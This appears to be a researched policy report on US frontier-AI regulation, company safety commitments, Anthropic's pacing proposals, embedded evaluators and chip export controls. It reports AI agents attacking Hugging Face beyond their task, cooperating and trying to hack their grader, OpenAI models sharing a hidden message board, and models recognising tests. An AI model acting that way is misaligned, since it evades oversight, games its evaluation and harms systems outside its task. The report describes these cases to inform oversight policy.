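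Meanwhile, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began to use powers it already had. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so a company that publishes a safety framework and then ignores it might be liable under federal law too. But this power works best after a company has misled someone, and it doesn't limit what a company may build.

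*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Because the question combined the two, some of those voters may have cared more about electricity bills than about dangerous models.

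The Associated Press article *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) describes Senate Democrats debating how to set AI rules quickly. In a letter released by his office (2026), Sen. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked the candidates for majority leader for a "day-one plan" that would include support for outside evaluators and clear rules to hold companies accountable.

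Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold as many as 56 of the 100 Senate seats. With 56, they would need four Republican votes to end a filibuster, which takes 60, and eleven to override a veto, which takes two-thirds. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto should push Congress towards light rules. Republicans also need votes from the other party. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* pointed out before the election that, even with their present majority, they needed seven Democratic votes to pass a new moratorium through the normal process. A federal law is therefore likely only if it offers something to both parties, most obviously safety duties in return for some preemption.

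### The premises of the argument from China

The argument against regulation rests on three premises:

1. Safety rules slow American developers down.
2. The delay is large compared with their lead over China.
3. China would use the delay to catch up or overtake them.

Even if all three are true, regulation could still be worthwhile. The argument also assumes that falling behind China would be worse than the harm the rules would prevent.

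The blogger Scott Alexander put numbers on the first two premises in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written in 2025. His estimate covers rules such as those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act:

1. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already test models for dangerous abilities. He puts their budgets at $5 million and $15 million a year, and allows $25 million for a large company to do similar work.
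2. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25–75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most about a thousandth.
3. People at AI labs told him that the main costs would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total ten times higher, or 1%.
4. He adds perhaps another 1% for the demands he expected next, which were outside audits and a way to verify where chips are.
5. He estimates that the United States has ten times as much compute as China. If training costs 2% more, the largest model it can afford is about 9.8 times as big as China's instead of 10 times.

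Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. At that rate, a 2% cost would shorten the lead by only three to six days.

He also considers what would happen if his estimate were off by a factor of ten and ten such rules accumulated. If each rule raised costs by 10%, training would cost 2.6 times as much, the advantage would fall from 10 to 3.9, and the rules would use up five to ten months of the lead. So the second premise looks false for the laws that states have passed, but it could become true if enough costly rules were added.

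The estimate is less helpful for rules that cause delay rather than expense, such as a mandatory three-month wait before release, though none of the state laws requires one. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a provisional order followed by one final order could suspend a model for 135 days. That is a long time in a close race, but the suspension would apply only after an official finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and other American developers could continue their work.

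Alexander thinks chip exports matter far more than safety rules. He cites projections that selling China advanced chips would cut the American compute advantage from 10–30 times to about two. He notes that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules favoured such sales, including David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. This inconsistency suggests that fear of China was not their only motive, though it doesn't make their argument wrong.

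On the third premise, Alexander describes China as a "fast follower" that accepts being one or two years behind on models and hopes to win by using AI better in factories, drones and public services. If so, rules on how people use AI could hurt the United States more than rules on how companies train it. His example is Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires institutions that use AI in decisions about people to complete yearly assessments. His account fits what Alvin Wang Graylin says about Beijing's priorities, but the more recent reports of Chinese work on self-improving AI count against it.

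### Whether dropping safeguards makes a country safer

Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that the United States and China are racing, and asks whether giving up safety rules would make either country more secure. He calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three false assumptions.

The first assumption is that a lead gained through deregulation would last. Abiri cites figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If rivals catch up this fast, a country that deregulates gives up its safeguards for only a few months' lead.

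His evidence against the second assumption, that rules slow innovation, is weaker. In a pilot of a federal risk-management framework, 67% of participants said it streamlined their work, but the framework is voluntary. Financial technology firms raised 15% more money after joining "regulatory sandboxes", but these let firms test products under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Investment in European AI grew by 80%, but that could have happened for many reasons. None of this shows that compulsory safety rules would speed up a frontier developer. Alexander's claim that they would slow it only slightly is easier to defend.

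Abiri disputes the third assumption, that racing without safeguards improves security. In the near term, he expects deregulation to leave a country more exposed to cyberattacks and mass disinformation. In the medium term, models could help small groups make biological weapons, and governments would have dismantled the checks on models and DNA orders that might stop them. In the long term, countries would rush to deploy human-level AI that they couldn't control. He calls the result "mutually assured deregulation" because in each case the country harms itself as well as its rival.

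His first point partly weakens his third. If dangerous abilities spread within months, American safeguards can't keep them out of models that Chinese companies release to everyone. The safeguards would still protect Americans from their own companies' mistakes, and they might give hospitals and software companies some time to prepare before similar models spread. But they would be much more effective if China had similar rules.

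Abiri and Alexander also disagree about America's lead. Alexander thinks it is large enough to survive a small setback, while Abiri thinks it is too short-lived to be worth much. The argument from China is most convincing if the lead is only a few months but whoever first reaches some decisive ability would keep the advantage, as might happen with recursive self-improvement.

### A patchwork of laws, and heavier ones later

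Many critics of the state laws accept that someone should regulate frontier AI. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, presents the bill as a national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Republicans often add that a patchwork would slow deployment and weaken American companies, according to Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground*. An opinion piece in The Dispatch argues that if models are as dangerous as some people claim, the federal government, rather than California, should regulate them. It also quotes Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, who worried about a patchwork even as he signed his state's AI Act.

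These critics have a point, even after accounting for Alexander's figures. A company can't easily train a separate model for each state, so the strictest state may in effect set the rule nationwide. Fifty legislatures could also together add costs that no single one would notice. So far, though, the frontier laws have been similar. CSIS finds that the same four measures recur in American and foreign legislation, so a company can reuse much of its paperwork. The burden is probably greater for businesses that use AI, which may face different rules on hiring, lending and health care in each state.

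The patchwork of state laws is also a reason to replace them with a federal law rather than with nothing. If Congress set a single standard of equal strength, companies would have less paperwork and the public would lose little protection at first. The public would lose more later if the technology changed and Congress failed to update the standard while the states were barred from acting. The SAFE AI Act would avoid this problem by letting states go further, but this would keep some of the patchwork.

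Others fear that modest rules will lead to stricter ones. Alexander concedes that activists usually start with small demands and then ask for more, and later events give this fear some support. The state laws of 2025 mainly required disclosure. By late 2026, members of Congress were proposing emergency powers to stop models, Hickenlooper wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, and Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had a bill to ban superintelligence. These proposals go well beyond the audits and chip tracking that Alexander expected next, and his 1–2% figure doesn't account for them.

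But the existing laws probably did little to cause this. Models had become far better at hacking, and in July some had attacked Hugging Face. Jacobs cited such incidents as a reason for her bill. Alexander argues that small rules now could prevent larger ones later, because governments overreact after a catastrophe. By this reasoning, a rule that halved the chance of a catastrophe would be worth 1% of training costs. The July attack was far from a catastrophe, but it still changed what Congress was willing to discuss.

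A ban on recursive self-improvement could set the United States back in a race more than any of the other newer proposals. AI already does a growing share of research at the leading labs, so a strict ban might slow them by much more than a few days. If China didn't adopt the same ban, the United States could lose the race, as the leader in the safety-floor example did once its own rule required more caution than its lead allowed.

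## Company safety commitments and the 2026 call to slow down

AI companies worry about losing ground to one another, much as the United States worries about losing ground to China. Several have still promised to hold back dangerous models, but they write these policies themselves and can change them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that the whole industry also had to slow down.

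### Safety frameworks and their clauses about rivals

A voluntary safety framework is a company's published set of if-then rules. The company names a dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and promises stronger safeguards if a model has it. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish such frameworks.

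The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model crosses the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, such as thousands of deaths, and the "Critical" threshold if it could create new ones. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it promises them during development too.

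Anthropic's policy originally used AI Safety Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to protect it better against theft and misuse. The 2023 version promised to "pause the scaling" of models whenever the company couldn't meet the safeguards for the next level.

Both companies later allowed themselves to relax their safeguards if rivals were less careful. In announcing its framework, OpenAI said "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed and announce the adjustment. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more careful than the rival. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly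 said "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own model would add little to the danger. The company would then also admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the unconditional promise to pause. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy still provides for delaying development when the risk of catastrophe is high, but only while Anthropic believes it has a "significant lead". In return, the company promised more public reporting on risk.

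| | What could loosen the safeguards | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Announce the change; stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, 2025 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk; press for regulation |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic no longer has a significant lead | Keep reporting on risk |

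In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. Anthropic's 2026 wording comes close to making that company policy. One argument for it is that a company that kept a strict promise while a careless rival overtook it might lose its influence without making anyone safer. But with clauses like these, one careless developer can lead all the others to weaken their safeguards, and each company judges for itself whether its rivals are careless enough to justify this.

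The clauses are good evidence for the political claim. Both companies described safeguards they thought worth having, then reserved the right to drop some of them because of competition. The law only partly prevents this, since California's SB 53 lets a developer rewrite its framework if it publishes its reasons.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, publicly resigned. AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) quotes his accusation that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

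Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, but he worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He had worked there for only four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, so he had no obvious reason to inflate the company's value, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He also thought people at the labs were sometimes too afraid of competitors, including China, and used that fear to justify pressing on.

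Coxon argued that researchers see the hazards clearly and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the study of how to get AI systems to behave as people intend), replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one.

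Coxon's account of race dynamics supports the political claim. Hubinger's admission is only weak evidence for the technical claim, since an unsolved problem may still be solvable.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

Four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down. He had taken a milder position in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compared frontier models to aircraft and asked for mandatory outside tests, with government power to block dangerous releases. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that could speed up the other three. He thought stricter measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon" but advised against getting ahead of the evidence.

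In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for going further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He argued that this process, if nobody restrained it, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

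The other reason was the attack on Hugging Face in July. Amodei stressed that the agents, acting as a group, had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves to help the others succeed and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. The damage was small, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He also did not see the attack as OpenAI's problem alone, because milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

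In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz wrote in August about an open letter that called for preparations to slow down if necessary. He also described how OpenAI had for months trained models that shared what was in effect a message board, and how it noticed this only after the attack on Hugging Face. This detail of the OpenAI case alarmed many readers.

Amodei thought a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models show such behaviour, and he believes that even an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. His case for slowing down therefore depends on the problem being solvable, while Yampolskiy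 believes it is not.

### The three steps and China

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make each model safe, and that outsiders should confirm they have done so. The term doesn't mean that companies should stop training models. He proposes three steps.

Under the first proposal, every frontier company would let a team of outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to doing this immediately, whatever its competitors did, and asked governments to require it of them too. Under the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Under the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic's only binding commitment in the essay was to let evaluators in,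 and it set no limit on the speed of its own development.

On China, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) sets out several levels of agreement that Amodei thinks possible, from easier to harder:

1. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
2. Tests of models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, for risks such as cyberattacks.
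3. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

He compares the third to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could make everyone much safer. But the pace of research is harder to measure than the number of missiles, and he admits in his plan that verifying such an agreement would be hard.

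Amodei also wants democracies to stay ahead while they negotiate. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He doesn't say which abilities the lead would have to be in, how large it would have to be, or how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Factories, energy and alliances matter too. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

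Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, so he and Amodei disagree about how much to risk for a lead. Amodei argues that the United States can slow down without losing its lead if export controls also hold China back. His plan therefore depends on a separate policy that Beijing has strong reasons to resist.

### What rivals endorsed, and whether they may agree on it

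Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded within hours, writing "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He promised that OpenAI would also take the first step of giving evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right". Musk made no commitments, and neither man agreed to limit how fast his company develops AI.

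Such a limit might be illegal if the companies arranged it themselves. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and a pact between Anthropic and OpenAI to improve their models more slowly could look like such an agreement. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver. Governments would only have to permit the talks, not join them. The European Union couldn't easily grant a similar waiver, because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004. Its nearest substitute is a set of assurances that covers only competitors who agree on sustainability standards.

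Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety, though he would welcome a federal framework, ABC News reports. He is right about anything a company can do alone, such as admitting evaluators or delaying a model. A common speed limit is different because each company slows down on condition that the others do. A statute could avoid the antitrust difficulty, since companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement with one another, and it would also bind a company that had refused to join the talks.

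### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic modelled its first step on banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that Anthropic had given six staff of the nonprofit METR access close to that of its own employees. According to Constantin, Anthropic had promised such evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Their task is to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models and how the finished models behave.

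Access to training matters because tests of a finished model are becoming less informative. Coxon told Mills that models recognise when people are testing them, and called this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". An evaluator who can see the training process has evidence beyond the model's answers. In OpenAI's case, someone with that access might have noticed the message board before the models attacked anyone.

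OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The two companies' terms differ:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff; other evaluators with less access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they may see | Roughly what an employee sees | What falls within each group's agreed scope |
| What they may publish | METR's own reports, which Anthropic can't veto; other evaluators have more limited rights | Their own findings |
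| What the company can hold back | Narrow redactions | Confidential information; it can also request delays |

Much depends on how the companies use their power to redact. Some redaction is reasonable, since a detailed description of a model's hacking methods could help criminals. But a company could also call an embarrassing finding confidential, and readers of the redacted report would have trouble telling which kind of material had been removed.

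Dave Karpf doubts that the arrangement can work. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. He argues that evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's engineers and have the same skills, but earn a fifth as much, will eventually apply for jobs there. If Anthropic's backers pay them as well as its engineers, they aren't independent. He thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company's fraud came to light. Karpf also cites SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has.

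METR's right to publish without a veto partly answers the objection, because an auditor who can go to the public is harder to capture than one who reports only to the client. But an embedded evaluator still has no authority to stop a training run, though it can check whether a company follows its rules and may help trace a breach. Amodei accepts that the arrangement should not stay voluntary and wants a law to require it of every frontier company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) notes that the White House has since advocated similar steps across the industry.

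### Five principles for a law

Part 2, published on 30 November, turns the plan into an outline for American legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the five principles:

- A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine every frontier model, and the government could block its release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
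- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The first two principles apply to models before they go on sale, the stage where European and Chinese law have their largest gap. Amodei asks that decisions to block a model follow a defined procedure, so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret. He also wants federal law to let states go further in most areas. The bills in Congress differ on this.

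The last principle is the same if-then rule that the companies wrote into their voluntary frameworks. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei would block any model that reaches certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. As a law, the rule wouldn't need a clause about less careful rivals at home, because they would have to obey it too. Chinese developers wouldn't have to, so for them Amodei relies on controls on chips and data centres, and on better protection against theft and copying.

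### How the speed limit would work

The speed limit is the newest idea of the five. Amodei proposes that a company that trains a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites Reuters for the 60 to 90 days.

A wait like this sets a minimum length for each cycle from one model to the next. If every new model had to wait 90 days before it could work on the next, a company could complete at most about four cycles a year, however quickly its AI did research. With a 60-day wait, it could complete about six. The rule would therefore have little effect while cycles were long and would slow development more as they got shorter, which is when people would have most trouble keeping up.

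Suppose a company now needs four months for each cycle. A 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 75%, and probably by much less, because researchers could keep using the previous model. If AI later cut the work to two weeks, the same wait would make each cycle more than seven times as long.

Companies might find ways around the rule. It would limit the number of cycles but not the size of the improvement in each, so a company could try to make each improvement larger. It would also apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could divide one large advance into several smaller ones that each fell below the threshold. To prevent this, the law would need a measure of capability that counted these advances together.

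Outside inspectors would find it hard to check compliance, because internal research leaves no product for them to buy and test. The embedded evaluators could check it, since they could see which model the researchers were using and for what. Neither the speed limit nor these checks would require knowing how to control a superintelligence, so the limit is technically feasible, whereas a guarantee of safety may not be. It is unclear whether the limit would slow development enough.

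### What Anthropic did on its own

Anthropic also applied a weaker version of some of these rules to itself. Its waiting period is 14 days, between a sixth and a quarter of what Amodei wants the law to require. During that period, it may use a new frontier model for safety and security work but not for research meant to make later models more capable. By the calculation above, a 14-day wait would still allow 26 cycles a year, so it would hardly restrain very fast self-improvement.

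Anthropic's other measures cost it more. It put off the main training run of its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve alignment and protect the model better against theft. Ortutay puts the delay at six weeks or more and notes that no particular incident caused it. Parekh adds that Anthropic:

- stopped the general release of new frontier models until it has better tools for detecting misuse;
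- began moving more than 100 technical staff from work on capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, after dozens had already moved;
- set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models;
- found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments, which matters given what happened to the company's earlier promise to pause. Still, they show that a leading company can slow down somewhat without a law requiring it. He considers six weeks a long delay because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Those labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so a six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of a lead that size.

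Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, eleven days after the company went public. One morning of trading is weak evidence, but it counts slightly against the idea that investors always punish companies for restraint.

### Whether the pace has slowed

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), is some of the best evidence on the speed of progress. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Perplexity expresses the same thing as a number of choices. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as someone guessing a coin toss.

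A language model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text, normally becomes harder to reduce as it falls. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, found that ten times as much compute lowered loss by about 11%. The next tenfold increase takes the same percentage off a smaller loss, so the improvement is smaller. Progress should therefore slow unless compute grows ever faster or researchers find better methods.

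METR found the opposite in OpenAI's data, calculating in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI thought that AI could conceivably bring a rapid series of further advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

This supports Amodei's first reason for alarm and gives no sign that his call slowed anyone down. However, the record covers only one company, and a faster fall in loss doesn't mean that dangerous abilities grow seven times faster. OpenAI published it only ten weeks after the September essay, and companies plan and train large models over months, so a real change of course might not be visible yet. The clearest slowdown so far is Anthropic's postponed training run, which doesn't by itself restrain OpenAI, Google or xAI.

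### Whether the front-runner should set the pace

Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is sincere but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. (OpenAI did put off going public in 2026 while it continued its safety work.) Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed slowing everyone down, and that the rules he wanted would force competitors to adopt tests Anthropic already ran. He expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. He would rather the government held AI companies liable for harm, and cites former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan's view that the agency could be much more aggressive.

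The race model supports part of this, since a shared minimum safety standard helps the leader and gives a hostile rival nothing. But people outside the race also benefit. The fact that Anthropic would benefit from a rule is a good reason to let someone else write the details, but not to reject the rule.

Karpf also claims that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. This doesn't fit the June essay, in which Amodei had already asked for a government power to block models, and it fits Part 2 even less. Stanton quotes Amodei as writing there that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company's defection would be enough to endanger the public. Karpf and Amodei are also closer on liability than Karpf suggests. Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have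 complied with every safety law.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, agrees with Amodei on liability, China and leaving states free to regulate. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes the strategy behind Anthropic itself. Amodei calls this strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic stays at or near the front, shows that careful practices are possible, and so puts pressure on others to copy them. Some of that pressure comes through recruitment. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in that practice.

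Mowshowitz likes the method but doubts that the trade-off is worthwhile. He argues that by racing towards superintelligence, Anthropic encourages others to race too, and that the safety standards they copy in exchange are "woefully inadequate". He adds that a company could set an example from second place. Amodei concedes that this works to some extent, but argues that a leader has more influence on others. He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

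Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree about the underlying technical claim. Amodei thinks good choices and enough time can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He also thinks the current kind of careful work handles most of the problems of today's systems but won't be enough for a superintelligence. If Mowshowitz is right, slowing the race would delay the danger by a year or two but not reduce it, unless researchers used the time to find new methods.

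## Controls on advanced chips

The United States cannot legally require a developer in Beijing to wait 90 days between models or let an evaluator into its offices, but it can refuse to sell that developer the chips it trains its models on, and it has mostly done so since October 2022. Amodei's plan for slowing frontier AI development depends on these controls working.

### Why chips are easier to control than models

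An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms for almost nothing, and people take what they know to their next job, but a chip can be in only one place at a time. The leading AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and frontier developers need a great many of them, so a big stock is expensive to build up. It is also hard to hide, because a large data centre uses as much electricity as a city.

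Very few companies can make them. A chip goes through these stages:

1. Design: Nvidia, in California, designs most of the AI chips on the market. Google, AMD and China's Huawei design others.
2. Machinery: The Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. Tokyo Electron in Japan and a few American companies supply other essential tools.
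3. Manufacturing: TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips.
4. Memory: Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make almost all the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor.
5. Assembly: TSMC and others join processor and memory, and companies such as Dell and Supermicro sell the finished servers to data centres.

Most of the companies that dominate these stages are in the United States or in places friendly to it. American law can also require a licence for a foreign-made chip if it was made with American technology. Control gets harder further down the chain, because a regulator can talk to the one maker of EUV machines, but finished servers go to thousands of buyers, some of whom resell them.

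### What the United States banned and later allowed

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the controls in October 2022. They restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. BIS says their purpose is to limit China's military modernisation and surveillance (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Nvidia responded by making versions of its chips for China that exchanged data with one another more slowly, which kept them just within the limits. A year after introducing the controls, BIS rewrote the limits to cover those chips. It also began requiring licences for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world.

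Since then the US has both tightened and loosened its controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips, which the Trump administration stopped enforcing that May. Another rule extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. In November 2025, during a trade truce with Beijing, BIS suspended that rule for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

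The largest concession came in January 2026. Until then BIS had presumed that it would refuse licences to sell certain advanced chips to China. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review, which opened the way for Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind its Blackwell line. The terms, set out by the Bureau of Industry and Security, included:

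- civilian use only;
- checks by the buyer to keep out unauthorised remote users;
- tests of every shipment by an independent laboratory before it left the United States;
- a list of remote users based in China and six other countries, or owned by companies there.

Few sales followed, partly because Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under licence. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter.

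In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed a gap it had left open for years. A Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could rent one in Malaysia and use it over the internet. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as the White House does. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese-headquartered companies. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there, and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

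"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 is rated at about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. That many H100s running for a year at 40% of their top speed would do about 10²⁵ operations, which is the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A Chinese company can rent that much from one operator without triggering the rule, and perhaps the same amount from an unconnected operator.

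### Smuggling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. Senators also asked him about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

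The day after the hearing, the chip analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman estimated in *No Red Flags* (2026) that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total had ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about 750,000 to a million chips.

Nanos and colleagues' public evidence comes from customs records. When a server made in Taiwan reaches China through Malaysia, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, while China records an import of Taiwanese origin. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports to China. Such mismatches are normal, and the customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell, so the gap alone proves little. The prices are better evidence. Indonesian and Malaysian figures imply an average of $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far more than an ordinary server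 costs, and the average jumped in 2026. Nanos and colleagues estimate the trade at about $11 billion or more this year, not counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Outsiders can check the customs figures, but much of the data behind the 1.5-gigawatt figure is private, and the analysts' firm sells it. Even so, chips clearly get past the controls on a large scale. Totals can show that smuggling happened without showing which reseller broke the law, so regulators have trouble tracing a breach even when they know about it.

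### The chip measures in the defence bill

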